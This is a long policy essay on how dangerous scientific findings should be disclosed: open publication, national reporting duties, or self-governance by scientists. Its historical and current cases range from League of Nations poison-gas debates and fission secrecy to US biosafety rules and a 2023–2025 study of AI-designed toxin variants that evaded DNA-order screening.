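An international body that appraised findings would sometimes have to keep a finding secret. Supporters of open publication think secrecy makes matters worse, because a discovery gives a military advantage only while one side alone has it. Once everybody knows about it, no government can use it to surprise an enemy, and people who might be attacked can prepare. On this view, a virologist who makes a dangerous discovery has a duty to publish it. She need not also report it to an authority, since its staff can read her paper.

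### The League of Nations and poison gas

Diplomats considered a plan of this kind soon after the First World War, in which both sides had used poison gas. Britain raised the subject in 1920 at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League's military advisers replied that banning laboratory research was out of the question.

On 28 September 1921, Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician then representing South Africa, proposed appealing to scientists everywhere to make all their discoveries public. *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), a history by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes his speech to the armaments committee of the League of Nations Assembly. Cecil argued that countries would use gas much less if each was convinced that its enemies could use the same weapon in return, and that publication was the best way to convince them.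 The committee agreed, writing that a nation would hesitate to use a weapon that its rivals also had, but would find the temptation "overwhelming" if it believed it had a secret invention.

Two delegates doubted the plan would work. The British representative expected governments to continue their research in secret. His French colleague thought full publicity was impossible and that only an agreement between governments could stop the use of gas. The Assembly therefore left open whether to make the appeal, which scientists would have been free to ignore. Its resolution of 1 October, quoted in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), asked a commission to examine whether it was "advisable" to appeal to scientists to publish their discoveries "in poison gas and similar subjects".

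The resolution went to the Temporary Mixed Commission, whose 29 members included politicians, employers, workers, economists and military officers. According to *Reduction of Armaments and a Treaty of Guarantee with Regional Agreements* (Levermore, 1922), they were there to represent society at large. The commission asked the League's Committee on Intellectual Co-operation how to enlist scientists. The committee replied that it could suggest no way to induce scientists to publish discoveries about poison gas. In 1922 the commission concluded that an appeal would serve no useful purpose.

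The commission gave three reasons. Publication would work against governments' efforts to restrict the spread of lethal weapons. Nobody could ensure that scientists in every country would respond, so the countries whose scientists did would be at a disadvantage in a war. The third reason, and the most damaging to Cecil's case, was that a new war gas has to be tested on a large scale, and only scientists working for governments under a pledge of secrecy could do this. Other scientists would publish the less dangerous inventions, the public would think it knew the worst, and the secret weapons would be as great a surprise as before. The commission thought this would be worse than no publication at all.

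This last objection is weaker for the virologist. She made her discovery at a university, without a field trial or a pledge of secrecy, so an appeal to publish could reach her.

### Effects without methods

Cecil then proposed that a small committee instead tell the public what the new weapons could do, without describing the "technical methods by which these things can be made or employed". In September 1922 the Assembly approved the idea and asked for the "fullest publicity" for the result.

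Cecil sat on the committee with three military officers. The League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923) sets out the committee's programme, which was to show what the most powerful weapons would do to people, animals, plants and a country's wealth, whether or not the laws of war allowed their use. The committee invited thirteen chemists and bacteriologists to contribute, and eight replied.

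Leaving out methods made the project acceptable, because no government had to give up a secret. Zanders also credits the project with changing how the League treated the subject. Many delegates did not want the League to write new rules of war, but they could hardly object to informing people about a danger so that governments could protect them. Cecil's proposal also contained the first mention of germ warfare in the League's public records. In 1925 diplomats drew on the experts' assessments when discussing how to restrict trade in such weapons. Those talks produced the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The report helped, but the talks on these weapons began with an American proposal on gas and a Polish one on germs.

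The substitute, however, gave up Cecil's original aim, which was to give every country the same knowledge so that none could gain by surprise. A description of effects let a government with a secret gas keep its advantage. The experts themselves warned that a hostile power could gain an immense advantage by secretly studying a harmful substance and then making it in quantity.

In 1923 Hungary suggested publishing research on protection against these weapons and making the results available in every country, as doctors already did with remedies for infectious diseases. This would have helped defenders directly. The Assembly's committee rejected the suggestion because it did not feel able to widen the experts' task. The idea also has a practical difficulty, because describing a defence can reveal a good deal about the attack. For example, the virologist could not explain how to improve current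 vaccines without indicating how her virus evades them.

In 1924 the League's Council left it to governments to publicise the experts' report, and Zanders knows of no country that published it. Its general contents reached the press anyway. Time magazine reported that future armies might use more than 1,000 gases and that a newly discovered one might practically annihilate a whole country. But one of the experts, Senator Paternò of Rome, had seen no reason to expect that chemists would find new substances of greater military value and be able to make them on a large scale. Readers who learned only about the gases' effects could not judge who was right.

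### Bohr's open world

The League's commission had also considered openness between governments. In 1923 it discussed a regular exchange of military information among member states. It admitted that general staffs would learn little from this, but it expected the open exchange to create confidence, unlike spying, which created distrust.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who helped explain nuclear fission, thought openness of this kind had to come before any control of atomic weapons. He had worked with the British and Americans on the bomb during the war. Physicists at first withheld their own papers on fission, and governments later imposed much stricter secrecy. From 1944 Bohr urged Allied leaders to plan for the bomb's consequences before the war ended. They did not take his advice, and on 9 June 1950 he made his case publicly in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

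Bohr believed that humanity would not give up the benefits of atomic energy, so it could not escape the danger by abandoning the science. He concluded that relations between states had to change radically. Atomic energy would need far-reaching controls, and he had hoped that states would cooperate with them loyally if no country was shut out of the industrial benefits. In passages that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, he also wrote that wartime secrecy had made the statesmen's task harder by preventing public discussion of something that affected every country.

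Bohr held that openness had to come first, even when this lost him allies. In 1950 campaigners asked him to support the Stockholm appeal, a petition to abolish nuclear weapons, and he refused. NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* quotes the historian Finn Aaserud, who explains that Bohr insisted any approach must start from a full exchange of information among nations. A government that can't see what its rivals are doing has good reason to suspect them of breaking a ban, and so to keep its own weapons. The talks of 1946 had stalled partly over whether disarmament or controls should come first. Bohr thought neither would work until each side could see what the other was doing.

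In a 1964 essay quoted in *bohr sees a second chance and ups*, by the blogger johnw, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr valued privacy because people need room to make mistakes and correct them. But Oppenheimer wrote that, in principle, anything that might threaten the world's security "would have to be open to the world". Taken literally, this would include the virologist's result. However, Bohr was mainly concerned with what states hid from one another, and a government could open its laboratories to foreign visitors without publishing every method used there.

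Bohr's letter came at a bad time. President Truman had announced in January that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War began two weeks after the letter. A Russian translation did not appear until October 1985, when a physics journal published it with an introduction, Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985).

Soviet policy changed soon afterwards. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes how Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, helped to open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel argues that this helped to end the nuclear arms race. This episode is the best evidence for Bohr's view, though the effects of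 openness are hard to separate from those of the wish to disarm, since Gorbachev wanted both. It also concerns programmes that outsiders could visit without anyone having to publish a bomb design.

### Defence, replication and public scrutiny

Scientists who favour publication today usually think of benefits closer to the laboratory. The most obvious is defence. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and vaccine designers in other countries started work within days. British regulators authorised a vaccine less than eleven months later. If the virologist published, other laboratories could likewise start on a vaccine against her altered virus, and health agencies could watch for similar changes in nature. She can't send her result privately to everyone who might help, because she doesn't know who they all are.

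Publication also lets other scientists check the work. A new result may be wrong, or may hold only under the conditions in one laboratory. If the scientist tells only a few officials, they may spend years preparing for a danger that doesn't exist, or dismiss a real one because nobody has confirmed it. The dispute over two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012 was partly about how much detail other scientists needed to use and check the findings.

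Finally, the public can't question a weapons programme it has never heard of. When SIPRI was deciding how much to publish about chemical and biological weapons, its researchers concluded that the benefits of better public debate would outweigh the harm from any dangerous knowledge they passed on. They wrote that secrecy mostly kept the public in ignorance, while "Governments find things out for themselves." While they were working, public concern grew in the United States, Congress held hearings, and the government renounced biological weapons, though SIPRI does not claim that publication caused this.

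### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Much of the argument for publishing depends on the claim that governments make dangerous discoveries on their own. If that is true, keeping a finding secret delays defenders without delaying attackers. A simple calculation shows how much this claim matters to the argument.

Suppose that attackers need *a* months to make use of a published finding, and defenders need *d* months to protect people against it. If the defenders are slower, publication leaves people exposed for *d* − *a* months. If the discoverer instead tells only a few trusted defenders, they have fewer people working on the problem and need longer, say *D* months. The attackers must first make the discovery themselves, which takes them *r* months, so people are exposed for *D* − (*r* + *a*) months. As long as there is some exposure either way, publication is better when

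*D* − *d* > *r*

In words, publication is better when secrecy would delay the defenders by more than it delays the attackers.

In a hypothetical example, attackers need 6 months after learning of the finding, and defenders need 24, or 30 if they work in secret. Publication leaves people exposed for 18 months. If a hostile government already has the finding, *r* is zero and secrecy leaves them exposed for 24 months, so publication is better. Cecil feared this case, and it also arose in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading and secrecy could not have slowed it. But if the attackers would take 36 months to make the discovery themselves, secrecy would be much better, because they would not be ready until month 42, a year after the defenders had finished.

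The calculation leaves out findings for which no good defence exists. The League's experts knew of no satisfactory way to protect the skin from blistering gases such as mustard gas. Publishing findings about such a weapon can prevent its use only if potential attackers fear retaliation, which was Cecil's original argument.

Fear of retaliation depends on what each side can do as well as what it knows. When Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, the gas's effects were well known, but Ethiopia could not retaliate with chemical weapons. Publication can even favour the stronger side, because a country with a large chemical industry can act on a published discovery sooner than one without.

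Cecil's argument is stronger when applied to well-armed states. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered the first nerve agent, which showed that Paternò had been too optimistic. Germany made large quantities and kept the secret through most of the Second World War, but never used the agent in battle. Historians give several reasons, including the fear of Allied gas attacks and a mistaken belief among German advisers that the Allies had nerve agents too. That belief seems to have helped restrain Germany, much as Cecil had predicted. But the temptation to use a secret weapon was not overwhelming, and Germany's other fears may have been enough to prevent its use.

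### When small groups can use the result

Cecil and Bohr were thinking about governments. A government has cities and an army that an enemy can strike, and it usually wants to survive. A small group may have no territory, may hide, and may not care whether it survives. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Chemists had known about sarin for decades, but that shared knowledge gave Japan no way to deter the group, because Japan could not threaten to use sarin in return.

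Publication also increases the number of people who can act on a finding. Suppose that 100,000 people have the skill to use a published finding and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is then nearly 10 per cent. Few of them could have made the discovery themselves, so *r* is very large for most of them. Withholding the finding would therefore delay them far more than it would delay a government.

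Readers need more than a published finding to make a weapon, though. Aum also tried to use biological weapons and failed, although the pathogens it chose were well known. Laboratory work depends on practical skill that papers don't fully convey, so openness is safer for findings that are hard to put into practice. This protection weakens as equipment improves and techniques become routine, and by then a published paper can't be recalled. Withholding a finding leaves the option of publishing it later, as long as someone reviews the decision.

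Cecil's compromise of publishing effects but withholding methods reduces this danger without removing it. News that something is possible is also an information hazard, because people learn from it where to look. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. If the virologist announced that existing vaccines have a weakness and shared her method only with vaccine developers, she would still have to decide which developers to trust, and she could not make them keep the secret.

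## The case for reporting to one's own government

A virologist who shares a dangerous finding with trusted colleagues can't make them keep it secret. Her government can prosecute people who disclose protected information, and it employs staff who have passed security checks. It can also pay for a new vaccine, close a laboratory or warn hospitals. An international body would have to ask governments to do nearly all of this. Supporters of national reporting conclude that researchers should report dangerous findings to their own government, which can act on them directly.

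Supporters of national reporting also doubt that any government would send its most valuable findings to a body that employed its rivals' citizens. Under a treaty, governments might therefore report only the findings they don't mind sharing. A national duty doesn't require a government to give up its lead, so it is more likely to cover military work.

### Atomic secrets in the United States

US atomic law gives the government its strongest claim over private discoveries. *Security Classification of Information* describes how Congress carried the wartime bomb project's strict controls into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which called the protected information "Restricted Data". According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the 1954 law that replaced the 1946 act defines the term as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special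 nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data needs no such decision, so lawyers describe it as "born secret". If a physicist with no government job or grant worked out a new nuclear bomb design at home, the design would be secret from the moment she thought of it. The National Academies explain that the US government may classify information that it does not own or control, and did not pay for, in only two cases: nuclear weapons information and patent applications.

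The government may not know that a discovery exists even if the law makes it secret, so section 151 of the 1954 act adds a duty to report. Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the government a complete description. They have 180 days from when they first have reason to believe that it is useful, unless they apply for a patent in that time. Unlike the treaties, this law places the duty on the researcher, and the discovery triggers it. But 180 days is a long time for a dangerous result to go unreported, and the law depends on the researcher realising what they have found.

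In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, a journalist, had put the article together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. No appeals court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

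### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to every field of technology, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes how it works. Patent Office staff screen each new application and send any that might affect national security to a defence agency. If the agency decides disclosure would be harmful, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the office must renew it whenever the agency says secrecy is still necessary. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order risks two years in prison and a fine of $10,000.

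One advantage of this procedure over a duty to report is that officials look for the danger themselves, so the inventor need not recognise that her invention is dangerous.

The table gives the Patent Office's figures, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Year to September | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded | Orders on private inventors |
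|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356, and none went to a private inventor. Over the five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders. The system therefore mostly protects inventions that the armed forces and their contractors already know about, and seldom covers discoveries by outsiders.

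Inventors have little protection against a bad decision. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that an agency head's opinion was enough to impose a secrecy order and that the Patent Office could not overrule it. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified. In one case, the Air Force declassified radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on their patent application stayed in place until February 1975.

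The act allows inventors to claim compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Agencies had denied ten of them. An inventor has to prove what the order cost her, yet the order forbids her to show the invention to the customers and investors who could establish its value. In 1980, the court in *Constant v. United States* accepted that lost financing and licences could count as damage, but after the trial it rejected the inventor's evidence as speculative.

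An inventor can avoid all this by publishing without a patent. The virologist might well do that, since her career depends more on papers than on patents.

### Dangerous biology in the United States

No US law automatically classifies a biological discovery when it is made. President Reagan's 1985 directive, which is still the basis of US policy, left the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and called for classification where national security required control. The National Academies add that, under a little-known condition in most government grants for unclassified technical work, a recipient who believes her results should be classified must limit their circulation and contact an agency with the power to classify them. So the virologist may already have a duty to report, but only if she thinks her result should be secret.

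The Biden administration's May 2024 policy set out a longer chain of reports. The lead scientist had to check her project against the categories of dangerous research and tell her university's review committee if it might fall into one. The committee would check her judgement and work with her on a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency would decide whether the project could go ahead. The agency's parent department also had to review work that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

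That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways. The order also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety staff's views of the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded.

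Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single national panel must review projects that could turn into such research before they receive funding. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group, and an officer at each university must certify the applications under penalty of law. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls into neither group.

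The policy also covers unexpected results. Suppose the virologist has a federal grant. Making a vaccine less effective is one of the listed outcomes, so if her altered virus could also do serious harm to society, she must stop work immediately. She must then notify her university's contact officer, its review committee and the funding agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report the result, she and her university could lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones in the life sciences for up to five years.

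This comes very close to a duty to report a discovery, and the deadline is far shorter than the 180 days in atomic law. But the requirement depends on who funds the research. If a charity funded the same experiment at the same university, the university would report it to its main federal funder only once a year. A company with no federal money would not have to report it at all, although the government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures. The policy acknowledges that stopping this research everywhere in the United States would require legislation.

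The virologist also has a reason to keep quiet. The government no longer funds the kind of work she would be reporting, so an honest report could end her project. The five-year ban gives her a reason to report, but only if she thinks somebody would find out that she hadn't.

Much of the system did not yet exist in early October 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national panel and until mid-January 2027 to write the new duties into their grants. The policy sets deadlines for their guidance in November and January. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, is keeping projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until it has set its own requirements, according to its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH was also collecting comments on a draft biosafety policy until 19 October. Its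 *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the draft would extend NIH's existing rules, which centre on genetic engineering, to all biological hazards.

Scientists disagree about whether the new policy will make anyone safer. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease and biosafety experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Critics of the earlier rules complained that they were too lax. According to *Reason* (2025), the federal panel set up to review the riskiest projects after 2017 examined only a handful and allowed almost all of them. The panel was never sent the US-funded coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, which *Reason* argues it should have reviewed.

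### What biosafety staff reported

Universities and companies do much of the work of deciding what to send. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed the people responsible for this work between 8 March and 10 April 2024, when policies from 2014 and 2017 were still in force. They wrote to 1,096 members of a biosafety association and contacts for university safety committees. Of the 541 who replied, they kept the 520 who worked in the United States.

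When asked whether their workplace did research covered by the government's policy on dual use research of concern, 126 respondents said yes, 231 said no, 50 said "I do not know" and 113 gave no answer. About 31 per cent of those who answered said yes, but the share of institutions doing covered research may be different, because several respondents may have worked at the same place. The 50 who did not know matter more for a duty to report. They were about one in eight of those who answered, even though most people in the survey had biosafety or biosecurity responsibilities.

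Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 14 per cent of those whose institution had one biosafety specialist said their institution did covered research, compared with 56 per cent of those whose institution had five or more. Institutions that do dangerous work probably hire more specialists, but a lone specialist may also miss work that a larger team would recognise. The survey can't show how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

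On average, respondents gave the dual-use policy 2.8 out of 5 for effectiveness in reducing risk. Those at universities rated the funding for overseeing dual-use research at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the programme that controls listed pathogens and toxins. That programme is based on a statute, whereas the dual-use policy was a condition of funding. Gillum and colleagues suggest that the legal mandate may explain some of the difference.

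### A licence for everyone in Canada

Canada's main duty depends on the pathogen, not on who funds the work. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, anyone who works with a human pathogen above the lowest risk level generally needs a federal licence. To get one, a research organisation must explain how it will manage safety and security risks. If a licence holder inadvertently produces a pathogen its licence does not cover, it must inform the health minister without delay.

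A Canadian company with no public money would therefore be covered, while a similar American company could fall outside the US policy. The US policy has this gap because it relies on grants, and another government can avoid it by passing a law. However, Canada's rule covers organisms more than ideas. If the virologist's altered virus stayed within the terms of her licence, the provision on inadvertent production would not require her to report what she had learnt from it.

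### Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency

Governments have also asked scientists to report voluntarily. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong methods of encryption, a subject the US National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. In 1978, the government put a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

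A study group convened by the American Council on Education then looked for a compromise. In 1981 it recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers did submit papers during the 1980s, so a government can obtain reports without compelling anyone. But such an arrangement covers only scientists who are willing to cooperate, and even they can publish over the government's objections.

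Another secrecy order showed how little control one government has over research done abroad. In 1987 the US Army obtained the order for a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and his colleagues had devised at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had already presented the method at conferences, and the government soon lifted the order.

The NSA also had a conflict of interest. It protected American communications but also broke foreign codes, so a paper that made everyone's messages safer could make its codebreaking harder.

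### When the government can use what it learns

The main objection to national reporting is that a government that receives a dangerous finding may use it. The best evidence comes from software flaws, which governments both repair and exploit. A government that learns of a flaw in a common program can help the maker fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other countries' computers.

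Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, which is often too soon for the maker to have repaired them. The rules also restrict publication before a repair is ready and forbid people to pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program, and told the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

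Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the reporting rule had probably helped them. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced how the ministry shared reports with other bodies, including some connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. These findings are good evidence that spies could see the reports but weaker evidence that they used them, since neither study followed a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack, and the hackers may just have become more skilled.

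Other governments also keep software flaws secret. In 2017 unknown people published hacking tools apparently stolen from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret for its own use. Attackers built the tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain, harming people with no connection to the agency's work.

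Supporters of national reporting reply that the law can limit what a government gains from a report. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report flaws in their products only when they learn that someone is already exploiting them. A company must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, both to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since attackers already know about the flaw, the report gives a spy agency less of an advantage than it would under the Chinese rule. Many security experts objected to an early draft because even these reports would give governments a list of unrepaired flaws. The requirement is too new for anyone to know whether governments will misuse the reports.

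A limit like this would be little use for the virologist's finding, because waiting until someone had used her method would defeat the purpose of reporting it. Her government could instead send such reports to a health agency, keep them from the armed forces and intelligence services, and have an independent committee check that these rules are followed. The July 2026 policy partly does the opposite, by letting intelligence and defence agencies contribute to the national panel's assessments. This is sensible because they may know which hostile groups want such a weapon, but it also makes the finding more likely to reach people who might want to use it.

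Supporters can also point out that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids a government from turning the virologist's report into a weapon, while no comparable treaty bans computer spying. But the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, so the ban protects people only when governments obey it.

A government that receives a report may also keep the finding secret from countries that need to prepare for it, and it can't require foreign scientists to report unless it funds them or they work on its territory. In 2004 an expert committee, quoted by the National Academies, warned that American oversight would "afford little protection if it is not adopted internationally". The committee wanted countries to agree on consistent rules. Countries could do that and still have researchers report their findings to their own governments rather than to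 an international body.

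## The case for leaving the judgement to scientists

Reporting to one's own government is a poor safeguard when that government might misuse the discovery. In the spring of 1939 three German scientists told ministries in Berlin about the military promise of uranium, just as a national duty to report would have required. Some scientists conclude that the people who understand a finding should judge it themselves and tell only those who can reduce the danger. These scientists usually know about a finding before any official does, and they can write to colleagues abroad without waiting for governments to agree. On this view the virologist should ask a few people she trusts, then perhaps approach vaccine makers or a health agency, and go to her government only if it could help.

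### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, proposed an arrangement like this in 1935. He feared that physicists would learn to start a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits makes others split, and that somebody would use it to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's plan to share dangerous results only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would never work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also thought secrecy was alien to science.

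Szilard, by then in New York, tried again after the discovery of fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, and Szilard thought it meant preparing as if the danger were real.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He suggested that physicists might have to keep some results private and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

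Fermi and Szilard had made the same discovery. Fermi disliked withholding it but went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

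Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for research on nuclear power. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany. An American press release had wrongly stated that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the result no longer seemed secret.

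One refusal was enough to end the plan, as we would expect from the unilateralist's curse. The Americans released their papers, and on 22 April the French published a further result that convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. That result prompted the letters to Berlin and a similar warning to the British government, and both countries then began official research. But the French had wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, so an agreement between the two laboratories might have gained some time.

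A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard was already withholding one of his papers, and he persuaded others to do the same. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his seat on the National Research Council to propose a committee that would screen papers for all American scientific journals.

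*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official account of the bomb project, describes how scientists vetted papers on fission. When editors were unsure whether to publish one, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to his subcommittee and told the editor its decision. Nobody had to take part, but the scientists cooperated fully. The arrangement was nominally still in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists had joined the war effort and had little to submit.

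The war was the main reason physicists accepted Breit's plan. German troops were defeating France as Breit wrote to editors, and one leading physicist told him he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Physicists also had less reason to fear losing credit to rivals. Lew Kowarski, a member of the French team, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that the French and Fermi's group had worked in "a kind of collaboration by publication" until the war began. After that, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Breit also told authors he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

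In the spring of 1940, before Breit began to screen papers, private persuasion had already kept one valuable result from Germany. Fermi's group had found that a common material would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and chose a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but it would at least have given German physicists a reason to recheck their measurement.

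In June 1940, before the committee was fully at work, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. They had failed to connect their work with fission. Even experts in one field can overlook what a finding means for a neighbouring field.

The physicists also had no control over what happened after they told their own side. Szilard helped start the American bomb project because he feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered before the United States completed its bomb, which the United States then used on two Japanese cities.

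### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

Scientists can sometimes report a problem directly to the people who can fix it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is requesting the code for a dangerous protein. In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to design altered versions of the toxin ricin. They asked two leading suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the designs through their software. According to eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, as many as 100 per cent passed undetected.

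Jacob Beal, who developed screening software at another company, RTX BBN, joined the effort to fix the problem. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) recounts that he asked his new colleagues, "Who can we safely tell?" Horvitz and Wittmann had first told the heads of the two suppliers. They also showed a paper on the flaw to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) quotes Horvitz recalling that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute the paper.

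The team borrowed its method from computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep it secret until the maker has repaired it. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the main screening systems had a first repair within a week or two. The researchers then widened the test from ricin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. In about July 2024, once better repairs were ready, they told the members of the industry's international consortium, which now includes more than 40 companies and organisations.

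The larger test used about 76,000 designs. Before the repairs, one screening tool missed more than 75 per cent of the potential toxins, according to a news story reposted by Event Frontier. Afterwards the tools missed about 3 per cent of the variants, Science News reported in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. These figures measure how well software recognised computer designs. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in an NPR story that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, carried by Michigan Public, 2025).

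The researchers spent far longer deciding what to publish than they had spent on the first repair. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible harm was too great to share anything. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work.

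*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025 after agreeing to an unusual compromise, under which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and software. The material is sorted into levels by how much it might help someone do harm. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) explains that applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. It can also release the material to everyone if the danger passes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely.

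This is strong evidence that scientists can handle a dangerous finding well without a legal duty to report it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Only a few companies could repair the flaw, and everybody in the field knew who they were, so secrecy hardly slowed the defence. The virologist could not count on having a new vaccine within weeks, because it would have to go through trials in people. She might also need help from laboratories she has never heard of.

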